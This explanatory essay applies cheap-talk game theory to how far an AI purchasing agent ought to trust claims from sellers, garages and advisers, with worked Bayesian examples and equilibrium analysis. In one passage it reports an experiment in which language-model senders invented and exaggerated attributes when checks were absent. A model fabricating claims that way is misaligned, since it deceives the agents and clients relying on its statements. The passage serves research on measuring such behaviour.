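# How much should an AI system believe an interested party? Cheap talk, verifiable evidence and rational scepticism as a benchmark

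## What is the benchmark, and why would an AI system need one?

The theory of strategic communication is the branch of game theory that studies messages from interested parties. One party knows something, another has to act without knowing it, and the first has a stake in what the second does. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the basic results, which show how far rational readers should shift their beliefs towards a claim, from fully to not at all, given what they already knew and what the writer stands to gain. These results can serve as a benchmark for any reader, and they have a new use now that language models have begun to read sellers' messages and spend other people's money based on them.

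### A seller, a purchasing agent and a used car

Suppose someone asks an AI purchasing agent, a language model with permission to make purchases, to find a used car. The agent finds one listed at $8,000 with the description "Gearbox in perfect order." The seller has driven the car for three years and knows whether that is true, but the agent doesn't.

The seller is the sender, the agent is the receiver, and the condition of the gearbox is the state. Before reading the listing, the agent has a prior, which is a probability for each possible state. In this example, the prior is a 60 percent chance that a car of this model and age has a sound gearbox. The agent then reads the message and chooses an action, either buying or walking away. The action and the state together determine each side's payoff. The car is worth $10,000 to the agent's client if the gearbox is sound and $4,000 if it is faulty,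 so buying gains $2,000 or loses $4,000, and walking away gains nothing. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Cheap Talk* (2024), build the general model from only these parts.

On the prior alone the agent should walk away, because buying has an expected payoff of 0.6 × $2,000 − 0.4 × $4,000 = −$400. Buying pays only once the probability of a sound gearbox passes two thirds. Bayes' rule tells the agent whether the listing lifts it that far:

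P(sound | claim) = 0.6 × P(claim | sound) ÷ [0.6 × P(claim | sound) + 0.4 × P(claim | faulty)]

Assume that every owner of a sound car makes the claim. What remains open is how many owners of faulty cars make it too. If one in four does, the probability after the message (the posterior) is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), or about 86 percent, and the agent should buy. Other shares give other answers:

| Owners of faulty cars who make the claim | Posterior that the gearbox is sound | Expected payoff from buying | Best action |
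|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +$2,000 | Buy |
| 25% | 86% | +$1,143 | Buy |
| 75% | 67% | $0 | Either |
| 90% | 62.5% | −$250 | Walk away |
| 100% | 60% | −$400 | Walk away |

The listing has the same wording in every row. Its strength as evidence depends entirely on how likely the seller would have been to write it if it were false. A long, fluent and confident description deserves no more belief than a curt one if the owner of a faulty car could have written it just as easily.

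The agent cannot look up that share and rely on it, though. Suppose it learns that only a quarter of the owners of faulty cars make the claim, and so buys whenever it sees one. The owners of faulty cars who have kept quiet are now missing a sale, so they have reason to start making the claim too. The share climbs past 75 percent, and buying on the claim is no longer worthwhile. An equilibrium is a situation in which this adjustment has stopped. The sender's message is his best choice given how the receiver responds, the receiver's response is its best choice given its beliefs, and those beliefs follow by Bayes' rule from what senders actually do. With this seller, who wants the sale whether or not the car is faulty, the agent does not buy in any equilibrium, whatever the seller writes in the listing.

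Equilibrium alone does not always determine what a receiver should believe. Bayes' rule does not specify beliefs after messages that nobody sends, so the theorist has to supply them. A cheap-talk game can also have several equilibria. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, a survey for general economists, point out that there is always one in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores every word, even when both would gain from an honest exchange. They call that outcome absurd between people who share a language. The choice of benchmark therefore needs a separate argument.

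### Three kinds of message

The sentence about the gearbox is cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defined as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell and Rabin observe that such talk doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff but can have a large indirect effect, because people respond to it. How much a listener should believe it depends on the speaker's interests. In their example, an employer has a demanding job and an easy one to fill. If an able applicant would be bored in the easy job and a less able one would be miserable in the demanding one, neither has a reason to lie about her ability, and the employer can believe her.

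Now suppose the seller attaches verifiable evidence, such as an inspection report that the agent can confirm with the garage that wrote it. In Wolitzky's formal distinction, a sender using cheap talk can choose from the same messages in every state, while with verifiable evidence the state limits the choice. The owner of a faulty car can still type "perfect order" but cannot produce a clean report, so P(claim | faulty) falls to zero and the posterior rises to 100 percent. If inspectors miss the fault in one out of twenty faulty cars, and every owner who has a clean report shows it, the posterior is still 97 percent. The seller can leave the report out, but a rational receiver can count the omission against him.

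The seller can also persuade the agent with a warranty, such as a promise to pay for any gearbox repair in the first year. Suppose his only other offer is $5,500 from a dealer who pays the same for any car of that age, so he gains $2,500 by selling to the agent instead. If the gearbox is sound, the promise costs him perhaps $100 on average. If it is faulty, the promise costs him $3,000, which is more than he gains from the sale, so he will not make it. Economists call a message a costly signal if it costs more to send when it is false. The agent does not need to check the gearbox or trust the seller, but it needs to know roughly what the promise would cost him if the gearbox were sound and if it were faulty, and that a court would enforce it. Farrell and Rabin nonetheless suspect that people share most information through ordinary talk.

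Real messages tend to mix these ingredients. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, built a game called MixTalk in which one language model writes to another about a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim. Each case has 12 or 24 attributes. The receiver can check half of them, but only a few times per case, and each check reduces its payoff. It has to decide whether to trust what the sender says about the rest. Each explicit claim reduces the sender's payoff, and there is a further penalty if a check exposes a false one. The researchers also replayed the game with one pair of models under different rules to see how much the possibility of checking matters. Without any checks or deductions for making claims, the sender invented and exaggerated far more and the receiver's estimates got worse. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about every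 attribute the sender mentioned, the sender largely stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable attributes instead. One pair of models is thin evidence, but the pattern matches what the theory predicts.

Some research on persuasion by language models starts instead from Bayesian persuasion. In this model, as Cheng and You (2025) describe it in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, the sender publicly commits to a reporting rule before the state is drawn. Few of the messages an agent reads fit that description. The seller looks at his gearbox first, then writes what suits him, and nothing binds him to a rule announced in advance.

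### Three kinds of adverse interest

Calling a sender's interests "adverse" doesn't specify how adverse they are or in what way. The theory has separate results for at least three cases.

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who wants a somewhat different action from the one that suits the receiver. In the standard version, the difference is a fixed amount. For example, a garage might tell an agent how much to set aside for car repairs. The agent wants the budget a to equal the true cost θ, and the garage wants it to be higher by a bias b. Wolitzky writes the receiver's payoff as −(θ − a)² and the sender's as −(θ + b − a)². If the true cost is $600 and b is $200, the garage's preferred budget is $800. It would still prefer $600 to $1,500, perhaps because at $1,500 the client would give up on the car and the garage would lose the job. Because the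 sender wants to exaggerate only up to a point, its message can still convey some of the truth.

The car's owner has no such limit, because he wants the agent to buy whether the gearbox is sound or faulty. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, study senders like him, whose preferences do not depend on the state. *Cheap Talk with Transparent and Monotone Motives* (2024) adds the feature most typical of selling, that the sender's payoff rises with the amount sold. Most advertisers and many job applicants are probably close to this case.

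The problem is worse still when the sender gains exactly what the receiver loses. For example, the sender may have bet against the agent on the car's resale price, so that every dollar the agent loses goes to him. Wolitzky notes that in such a zero-sum game every equilibrium gives both sides the same payoffs as babbling. This result requires the gains and losses to match in size. It is not enough for the two parties to rank the possible actions in opposite order.

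The seller's interests, unlike those of the man with the bet, are only sometimes opposed to the client's. If the gearbox is sound, a sale at $8,000 leaves the client $2,000 better off and the seller $2,500 better off. Their interests clash only when it is faulty. When interests partly align, a seller's advice can help both sides, as in an example that Wolitzky takes from the economists Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller has two goods and does not mind which one the buyer takes. The value of each to the buyer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and so is the value of keeping the money. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects either good to be worth 1/2 and buys half the time. If the seller says which is better, the buyer expects that one to be worth 2/3 and buys two thirds of the time. The seller has no reason to lie about the ranking, and both sides benefit. Advice from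 the man with the bet could never help both sides. So if an experimenter tells a model only that the sender is "adversarial", the right response is still undetermined.

### What a count of changed minds leaves out

Researchers often measure persuasion by how far the receiver's stance moves. Cheng and You score a sending model by how close the receiver's final stance is to the sender's target, regardless of whether the facts support that target. This is reasonable for studying persuasive power, but it cannot show whether the receiver responded well.

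Two purchasing agents read the gearbox claim, and both raise their confidence from 60 percent to 86. The first works in a market where a quarter of the owners of faulty cars make the claim, so it has moved exactly as far as it should. Buying on the claim earns its client an average of $800 per listing considered, including the listings it skips because they lack the claim. The second works in a market where all owners of faulty cars make the claim, so the claim carries no information and each purchase loses $400 on average. Counting changed minds would give both agents the same score, but the second shows credulity, which means moving further towards a claim than the benchmark warrants.

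The opposite error is over-scepticism, where an agent changes its belief less than the benchmark warrants. An agent that stays at 60 percent in the more honest market never buys, so its client forgoes the $800. Both errors can be judged against the no-message payoff, which is what the receiver would earn by ignoring the sender and acting on its own information (here zero, from walking away). The credulous agent earns less than that, and the over-sceptical agent never earns more. Cognitive scientists call the skill of avoiding both errors, by adjusting trust to the sender's intentions and incentives, vigilance.

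Comparing the receiver's verdicts with the truth is better than counting changed minds, but it can penalise a rational receiver. When every seller claims a sound gearbox, the rational agent rejects them all, although six in ten are telling the truth. A tally of wrongly rejected truths would count every truthful seller it rejected as a failure. Mahmud and colleagues keep a tally of this type, which they call paranoia. It adds up the true claims that a receiver's final estimates contradict, weighted by importance. Of the five models in their tournaments, GPT-5-mini had the highest paranoia score and also, by a small margin, the highest average payoff as a receiver. This shows that a receiver can reject more true claims than its rivals without earning less. It doesn't prove that GPT-5-mini's distrust was right, because the payoff includes what each model spent on checks.

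Computing the benchmark requires knowing the prior, the payoffs and the sender's interests. The experimenter sets these in a laboratory, but in a live market they are usually guesses.

### Agents that already read interested messages

The clearest documented case is a small one from December 2025, when the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude trade second-hand goods for 69 of its employees, each with a budget of $100. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the agents wrote the listings, read one another's offers and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, without asking their humans for approval. One selling agent described a folding bike as ten years old and in need of some care, with "plenty of life left in it", and asked $75. The buying agent brought up the tyres and the latch and settled at $65. In a parallel run, with a smaller Claude model doing the selling, the same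 bike went to the same buyer for $38. The $27 difference came from the bargaining, but we cannot tell from the prices alone whether the buying agent believed too much or merely haggled badly.

Health insurance involves far more money, though the evidence there is less direct. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports the results of a survey of 93 health insurers by state regulators in the United States. Of the 76 that sell individual major medical plans, 52 reported AI or machine learning in connection with approving prior authorization requests, in which a provider asks the insurer to agree to a treatment beforehand, and 9 reported it in connection with denying them. The approval figure, given as 68 percent in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (Kansas Legislative Research Department, 2026), includes companies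 still exploring the idea. Some insurers mentioned tools that check whether a patient meets the clinical criteria by scanning medical records, which come from providers with a stake in the decision. But the regulators counted ordinary regression models as AI, so the survey does not show how many insurers use a language model to read the records.

Anthropic did not make its marketplace especially competitive or adversarial. Its sellers were colleagues who would hand over the goods to buyers in person, so they had little to gain from a false description. The company warns that agents dealing with corporations might face very different incentives.

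## When does a costless claim carry any information?

A costless claim can carry less information when its sender stands to gain from a false description, and Crawford and Sobel's model gives a way to calculate how much less.

### Why the garage cannot simply be honest

The garage from the earlier example again tells a purchasing agent how much to set aside for repairs. Suppose the true cost θ, measured in thousands of dollars, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the agent sets a budget of a, the agent again loses (a − θ)² and the garage loses (a − θ − b)². Both sides know that the bias b is 0.12, so the garage always wants the budget to be $120 more than the true cost.

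Suppose the garage reported the exact cost and the agent believed it. With a $400 job, the garage would do better to write $520, because the agent would then set the budget the garage wants. If the agent expects this and subtracts $120 from every figure, the garage can add another $120, and it can offset any other fixed discount the same way. Whenever the agent can work out the exact cost from the message, a garage with a $400 job gains by sending what a garage with a $520 job would send. So neither reporting the true cost nor adding a constant mark-up to it is an equilibrium for any b above zero. Even so, language models acting as senders roughly added a constant mark-up in the experiments in *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026).

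A vaguer report can still be credible. If a garage with a $400 job prefers the larger of two budgets, so does every garage with a more expensive job. The costs that lead to any one budget must therefore form an unbroken range, so the garage in effect reports only the interval that contains the cost. Its wording may look more precise, since it could write "$700" for every cost above some threshold, but a rational agent would read that as "above the threshold". The agent then sets the budget at the midpoint of the interval, which minimises its expected squared error.

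The boundaries have to lie where the garage has no reason to misreport. Call them t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1. A garage whose cost is exactly t_j must be indifferent between the budget for the interval below and the budget for the interval above. Since it wants t_j + b, that figure must lie halfway between the two budgets:

t_j + b = ½ × [(t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2]

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

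t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one before. If the intervals were equal in length, the two budgets would be equally far from the true cost of a garage at the boundary, and the garage would choose the higher one. Lengthening the upper interval raises its midpoint until the higher budget is so far above the true cost that the garage no longer prefers it.

With b = 0.12 there is room for two intervals. If the lower one has length t, the upper one has length t + 0.48, and together they make 1, so t = 0.26. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) gives the two-interval boundary as 0.5 − 2b. The agent budgets $130 when it hears "below $260" and $630 when it hears "above $260". A garage with a $260 job wants $380, which is $250 from either budget. A garage with a $250 job wants $370, which is closer to $130, so it sends the low message.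 A garage with a $270 job wants $390, which is closer to $630, so it sends the high message.

A garage with a $300 job wants a budget of $420 but has to choose between $130 and $630, so it takes $630. It would have preferred a budget of exactly $300, but it cannot make that figure believable.

### How quickly the information runs out

If the shortest interval has length ℓ, the N intervals have a combined length of Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. This leaves a positive ℓ only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1, and the biggest N that meets the condition is the largest possible number of intervals. The agent's expected loss follows from the lengths. The cost falls in an interval of length L with probability L, and the expected squared error inside it is L²/12, so the interval adds L³/12 to the loss. Summing over the intervals gives

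expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The table shows the results of both formulas. The last column is the square root of the loss, which gives a typical error in dollars for the repair budget.

| Bias b | Most intervals N | Boundaries | Receiver's expected loss | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.0033 | $57 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.0132 | $115 |
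| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.0263 | $162 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.0352 | $188 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.0833 | $289 |

At b = 0.25, the lower of two intervals would have length zero. When b is 0.25 or above, the only equilibrium is babbling, in which the agent budgets $500 whatever the garage writes.

Even a small bias causes surprisingly large errors. If a garage wants only $10 too much, the agent's typical error is $57. A low figure deserves more credit than a high one because it runs against the garage's interest. With the same $10 bias, the lowest interval is $23 wide and the highest $263, so a rational agent can take a low figure almost literally but should treat a high one as a rough indication.

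The effect of a bias depends on its size relative to the agent's uncertainty. If the cost could be anything up to $1,000, a $250 bias prevents any informative communication. If the cost could be anything up to $10,000, the same bias gives b = 0.025, which allows up to four intervals.

The vagueness hurts the garage too. In any of these equilibria, as Srivastava and colleagues note, its expected payoff is lower than the agent's by exactly b². With b = 0.12, the garage expects to lose 0.0496, whereas it would lose only 0.0144 if it could guarantee its honesty. Both sides would also do better than in equilibrium if the agent could bind itself to budget whatever figure the garage named. The agent would then overspend by $120 at most, which is less than its typical equilibrium error of $188. This works only because the garage wants a limited amount of extra spending, and an agent that is free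 to reconsider would start subtracting the $120. The equilibrium is thus a benchmark for a receiver that chooses its response after reading the message.

The 4b rule and the cut-off at 0.25 are specific to the case of a uniform state and squared losses, but Crawford and Sobel show under much more general assumptions that the sender reports only an interval. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found errors in the published proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof.

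### A seller who always wants the sale

The owner of the used car wants the sale whether or not the gearbox is sound. The agent starts out 60 percent confident that the gearbox is sound and needs to be at least two thirds confident to buy, so it does not buy in any equilibrium, whatever set of messages the owner can choose from.

If one message made a purchase more likely than another, every owner would send it, whatever the state of his gearbox, and nobody would send the other. So all the messages that owners actually send must lead to the same chance of a sale. The agent's beliefs after those messages must average out to its prior of 60 percent, so at least one message leaves its belief at 60 percent or lower. The agent does not buy after that message, so it does not buy after any of them. If the prior were 80 percent, by the same argument the agent would buy whatever the owner wrote, so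 in both cases it does what it would have done without a message.

The messages could still carry a little information. One phrase might leave the agent at 55 percent and another at 65, as long as neither reaches two thirds. In equilibrium, then, messages can shift the agent's stated belief but not its decision. The argument also assumes that the agent is certain of the owner's motive. If some owners would tell the truth regardless, the agent should give an owner's claim some weight.

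If the owner is replaced by the man who has bet against the agent and wins exactly what it loses, he wants the agent to buy faulty cars and pass up sound ones. If the word "sound" made a purchase more likely, he would write it about faulty cars and write "faulty" about sound ones. The agent would then do well to buy the cars he called faulty, so he would switch the labels. In any equilibrium, his words make no difference to what the agent earns, because the agent can secure a payoff of zero by ignoring him, and he can hold the payoff to zero by writing the same thing about every car.

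Talk fails in both cases, but the failure prevents sales that both sides would have wanted only in the owner's case. When the two sides share some interest of this kind, theorists have found several settings in which a heavily biased sender can convey some of the truth.

### Ranking two things when you want to praise both

A sender who would exaggerate everything, like the seller of two goods described earlier, can sometimes make a believable comparison, because playing up one thing means playing down another. *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows that the comparison can be believable even when the sender favours one of the things compared.

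In their example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are, θ₁ and θ₂, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The network gains when its audience thinks either scandal is more serious, and it gains four times as much from the first. Its payoff is 4a₁ + a₂, where a₁ and a₂ are the audience's estimates. Suppose the network only announces which scandal is worse. If it names the first, the audience estimates 2/3 and 1/3, and the network's payoff is 3. If it names the second, the estimates are 1/3 and 2/3, and the payoff is 2. The network would therefore name the first every time, so the audience would ignore the announcement.

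Tilting the comparison solves this problem. The possible pairs (θ₁, θ₂) form a square, and the network announces on which side of a line through its centre the true pair lies. Rotating the line by 180 degrees swaps the two sides, so the message that was worth more to the network becomes the one worth less. Since the values change smoothly as the line rotates, the two messages must be worth the same at some angle. With weights of 4 and 1, the line is roughly θ₂ = 0.32 + 0.36θ₁. If the truth lies above it, the network plays up the second scandal and the audience estimates 0.44 and 0.74. If the truth lies below it, the network plays up the first and the audience estimates 0.56 and 0.26. Each pair of estimates is worth 2.5, so the network has no reason to lie, but it can play up the more profitable scandal only slightly.

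Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that such a comparison exists for any continuous preferences that do not depend on the state, provided there are at least two attributes. If the sender's payoff is a weighted sum of N estimates, a series of finer comparisons can reveal almost everything in N − 1 dimensions. The remaining dimension is the one that determines the sender's payoff. A car seller might credibly convey that the gearbox is better than the bodywork, but nothing he says can raise the agent's overall estimate of the car when its attributes are weighted as they are in his payoff. Comparisons therefore help an agent choose among options or match a car to a client with particular needs, but they help much less in deciding whether to trust the seller's goods at all.

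The audience also has to know the weights. If the network's weight on the first scandal were 4.1 instead of 4, playing it up would be slightly more profitable in every state, and the network would always do so. *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (Steg, Garashli and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that none of these informative equilibria survives slight uncertainty about the sender's preferences. Chakraborty and Harbaugh had shown that some communication survives if unusual preferences are rare enough, or if the possible preferences are few and the attributes more numerous. The results differ because they assume different kinds of uncertainty. An agent that knows a seller is biased, but not how strongly on each point, has little basis for relying on his comparisons.

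### Spoiling the profitable recommendation

A sender can also gain credibility by making his favourite message less reliable. Lipnowski and Ravid illustrate this with a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms. Exactly one reform is good, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank receives a payoff of 0 if the lawmaker keeps the status quo, 1 if he passes reform 1 and 2 if he passes reform 2, regardless of which is good. The lawmaker will pass a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure it is good.

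An honest think tank would earn 1 from recommending reform 1 and 2 from recommending reform 2, so it would be tempted always to recommend reform 2. Suppose it gives in to the temptation part of the time. When reform 2 is good, it always recommends reform 2. When reform 1 is good, it still recommends reform 2 in one case out of three. The lawmaker's confidence after hearing "reform 2" is then

(1/2) ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

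At exactly 75 percent the lawmaker is indifferent, and he passes reform 2 half the time, so recommending it is now worth 1 to the think tank on average. Recommending reform 1 is also worth 1, because the lawmaker hears that message only when reform 1 is good and so always follows it. The think tank has no reason to prefer either message, so what it says is informative.

Only one of the two messages benefits the lawmaker. In the version that Steg and colleagues use, he gets 3 from the status quo, 4 from the good reform and 0 from the bad one. Without advice, he keeps the status quo and gets 3. When he hears "reform 2", he still expects 3 whether or not he passes it. When he hears "reform 1", which happens a third of the time, he gets 4. A salesperson who earns a higher commission on one model is in the think tank's position. It would be a mistake to give the salesperson's two possible recommendations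 the same weight, because only a recommendation of the other model is valuable to the buyer.

The owner with one car to sell cannot use this method, because he has no second-best outcome to recommend against his own interest. A sender who cares about the amount of activity but not its direction can communicate more. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a broker who earns a fee on every trade, whichever way the client trades. If the client's current holding matches what he would choose without advice, the broker can credibly tell him whether the right holding lies above or below a cut-off. Lowering the fee makes the information cheaper but does not change what the client learns.

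### Adding a second interested party

A second biased source can be worth consulting, depending on the direction of its bias. Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, studied a decision maker who consults two experts in turn. They found that consulting both always helps if the experts are biased in opposite directions, but never helps if they are biased in the same direction.

For the repair budget, a second garage that also wants more money therefore adds nothing useful. An insurer would help, because it has to pay the bill and so wants a lower figure. Intuitively, the second garage has little reason to correct an inflated estimate, while the insurer gains by doing so. Still, one round of advice from a garage and the insurer does not reveal the exact cost in any equilibrium. Krishna and Morgan find that a longer debate, in which the experts can rebut each other, may reveal it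 when their biases are opposed.

Battaglini (2002) found a way to get the whole truth from two experts when the question has more than one dimension. Suppose a repair bill consists of parts and labour. A supplier wants the parts budget to be too high and has no stake in the labour budget, while a mechanic who charges by the hour wants the labour budget to be too high and has no stake in parts. The agent asks the supplier about labour and the mechanic about parts, and sets each budget from the answer. Neither can influence the budget he wants to inflate, so each can tell the truth, however strong his bias. The method needs both experts because repairs that need expensive parts often need many hours as well. If the supplier were the only source, a high labour figure would lead the agent to expect a high parts bill too, which would give the supplier a reason to exaggerate labour. Chakraborty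 and Harbaugh point out that this kind of problem prevents Battaglini's method from extending to a single expert.

These constructions assume that the senders observe the state accurately and do not work together. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) used a multi-sender extension of Crawford and Sobel's one-dimensional model to look for equilibria that persist when the senders may observe the state with some error. None of these equilibria fully reveals the state, and the senders again report only intervals. Consulting senders with small and opposite biases is still advisable.

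### Which equilibrium should count?

Every one of these games has a babbling equilibrium, in which the garage writes figures at random and the agent ignores them. The agent has no reason to heed random figures, and the garage has no reason to write anything else if it will be ignored. With b = 0.12 there are two equilibria, and an agent that hears "above $260" budgets $630 in the informative one and $500 in the babbling one. With b = 0.01 there are seven, one for each number of intervals from one to seven. So the theory limits how much a costless claim can convey but doesn't guarantee that it conveys anything.

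Crawford and Sobel offered a reason to focus on the ceiling. Before the garage inspects the car, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, so they would choose it if they could agree in advance. After the inspection, they may disagree. A garage that finds a $380 job wants a budget of $500, which is exactly what the agent would set if it ignored the garage's claim, so this garage would prefer to be ignored.

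Farrell proposed a different test in 1993, based on the fact that people who share a language can always say something unexpected. As Steg and colleagues summarise it, an equilibrium fails if the senders in some group of states would all gain from being recognised as that group, and no sender outside it would gain from being mistaken for a member. In the babbling equilibrium with b = 0.12, the agent budgets $500. A garage could write, "The job costs more than $507, and you can believe me because only a garage with such a job would want you to." An agent that believed this would budget about $753. A garage with a job above $507 prefers $753 to $500, and one with a cheaper job does not, so the claim is credible and the babbling equilibrium fails the test.

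The two-interval equilibrium also fails the test, because the credible speech "more than $593" would raise the budget from $630 to about $797. In this model, the test rejects every equilibrium for any bias between 0 and 0.5, even when babbling is the only one. The test shows clearly what is odd about babbling but doesn't provide an equilibrium to replace it.

In 2008, Chen, Kartik and Sobel proposed a weaker condition, "no incentive to separate", which concerns only the garage with the cheapest possible job, one that costs $0. The bias gives garages a reason to overstate their costs, so a claim to have a $0 job is the least suspicious. An equilibrium fails the condition if that garage would rather the agent knew its true cost. With b = 0.12, the garage wants a budget of $120. Babbling gives it $500, which is $380 too much. If the agent knew its true cost, it would get $0, which is only $120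 too little, so babbling fails. The two-interval equilibrium gives it $130, which is $10 too much, so that equilibrium passes.

In the uniform model, this condition always selects the equilibrium with the most intervals. The cheapest garage is content exactly when the first interval is no longer than 4b, which is also when no further interval would fit. When b is 0.25 or more, babbling satisfies the condition.

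Models in which lying has a small cost give the condition some support. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second channel on which misreporting is costly, then let that cost shrink until the game was arbitrarily close to pure cheap talk. When the sender has an upward bias, the well-behaved equilibria of certain games of this kind approach those that meet the condition. The argument is less helpful when the sender wants to pull every decision towards the middle, because the sender who should be content could then equally well be the one in the lowest state or the one in the highest.

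There is a reasonable case, then, for using the most informative equilibrium as the benchmark for a garage with a modest upward bias. The case is weaker for salespeople and think tanks, whose preferences do not depend on the state. Farrell's test is almost no help there, because such a sender wants the receiver to believe the same claims whatever the state is. In the think-tank example, the think tank can get any payoff from 0 to 1 in some equilibrium. Steg and colleagues asked which of these equilibria still have close counterparts in games where the sender's preferences depend very slightly on the state. If counterparts must exist for every small change in preferences, only payoffs that need no communication survive. If they need only exist for some whole range of small changes, two payoffs remain in this example, 0 from babbling and 1 from the informative equilibrium described above. It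 can therefore be rational for a lawmaker either to disregard the think tank or to act on its recommendation of reform 1, depending on how the think tank chooses its words.

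## How much should a claim be discounted when the sender's motives are uncertain?

An agent is rarely certain that a seller would say whatever it takes to make a sale. If some sellers tell the truth even when it loses them the sale, the weight a costless claim deserves depends on how common such sellers are.

### One claim, two possible motives

Take an older model of car, of which only 30 percent have a sound gearbox. At the asking price, the agent gains $2,000 by buying a sound car and loses $2,000 by buying a faulty one, so it should buy only if it is more than 50 percent confident. An honest seller reports the true condition, while a strategic seller always writes "sound". Let p be the prior probability that the gearbox is sound, and h the probability that the seller is honest, whatever the state of his car. Every owner of a sound car makes the claim. The owner of a faulty car makes it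 only if he is strategic, which has probability 1 − h. Bayes' rule then gives

P(sound | claim) = p ÷ [p + (1 − p)(1 − h)]

| Probability h that the seller is honest | Posterior that the gearbox is sound | Expected payoff from buying | Posterior that the seller is honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −$800 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | −$605 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | −$154 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | +$1,243 | 0.73 |

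The posterior reaches 0.5 when (1 − p)(1 − h) equals p. For p = 0.3, that means h = 4/7, or about 0.57. If half of all sellers are honest, the claim should raise the agent's confidence from 30 to 46 percent, but the agent still shouldn't buy. For 90 percent confidence, about 95 percent of sellers would have to be honest.

In the first used-car example, more owners of faulty cars made the claim once it worked. Here, the share of those owners who make it stays at 1 − h even if the agent acts on the claim, because the strategic sellers already make it and the honest ones never will.

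The last column shows that praise should also lower the agent's opinion of the seller. A strategic seller always praises his car, but an honest one does so only 30 percent of the time. So when half of sellers are honest, only 23 percent of those who write "sound" are honest. Only an honest seller admits a fault, so the agent should believe an admission completely.

A sender may also be ignorant rather than dishonest. Srivastava and colleagues added this possibility to the model of the garage that exaggerates repair costs. A garage that has not inspected the car and wants the largest possible budget always sends the high message. With a bias of $120 and a 20 percent chance that the garage is of this kind, the agent should budget $587 after the high message instead of $630. Some informed garages with middling jobs prefer this lower budget, so they switch from the low message to the high one.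 The repair cost above which an informed garage sends the high message falls from $260 to $232, and both the agent and the informed garage do worse on average.

The result can reverse if the ignorant garage prefers a small job, so that doubt about a source makes its messages more useful. That garage always sends the low message, so the agent sets a higher budget after that message, and more of the informed garages are willing to send it. With a bias of $200 and a 10 percent chance of such a garage, the boundary moves from $100 to $227, and the agent's typical error falls from $247 to $232.

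### How a dishonest seller builds a record

Now suppose the same seller lists two of these cars in turn, and the agent learns the condition of the first before it reads the second listing. Half of sellers are honest. A strategic seller would make $500 on the first sale and $1,000 on the second. By the second listing, his reputation no longer matters to him, so he writes "sound" whatever the car's condition. The agent will buy the second car only if it is at least 57 percent confident that the seller is honest.

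If the first car is faulty, the strategic seller can lie about it, take the $500 and lose all credit. Or he can admit the fault and hope to sell the second car. If strategic sellers always lied, the agent would not buy the first car, while an admission would prove honesty and secure the larger sale. If they always admitted the fault, an admission would tell the agent nothing, and the second claim would fail. In equilibrium they admit it three times out of four. The agent's confidence in a seller who has admitted a fault is then

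0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.57

At that level, the agent is indifferent about buying the second car and buys it half the time. Admitting a fault in the first car therefore earns the strategic seller $500 on average, the same as lying about it. The agent would believe that lie with 77 percent confidence. If the larger profit came first, the strategic seller would admit only one fault in seven.

An admission proved the seller honest in the one-off case, but here it raises the agent's confidence only from 50 to 57 percent, because strategic sellers make admissions too. A good record from small deals is weak evidence of how a seller will behave when more is at stake.

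In the general theory Sobel (1985) developed in *A Theory of Credibility*, people become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and they sometimes benefit from exploiting that credibility. Bénabou and Laroque (1992) studied advisers with imperfect information. An adviser whose interests oppose the client's sometimes tells the truth to build a reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it. Because a wrong forecast may be an honest mistake, one lie need not destroy the adviser's credibility.

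### Why an honest adviser may shade the truth

Both of these models assume that a well-meaning adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001) asked in *Political Correctness* whether she would. In one of his examples, an investor is deciding how much of a risky asset to buy. The asset is equally likely to do well or badly, and the adviser's research predicts the outcome correctly with probability γ. With probability h she wants exactly what the investor wants. Otherwise she wants him to buy as much as possible, perhaps because she has surplus stock to unload.

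If the two will never meet again, the well-meaning adviser reports her research and the biased one always says "buy". An investor who hears "buy" should then put the probability that the asset will do well at

(1 − h + hγ) ÷ (2 − h)

With perfect research (γ = 1), this formula is the same as the one for the car seller with p = 0.5. With h = 0.5 and γ = 0.8, it gives 60 percent.

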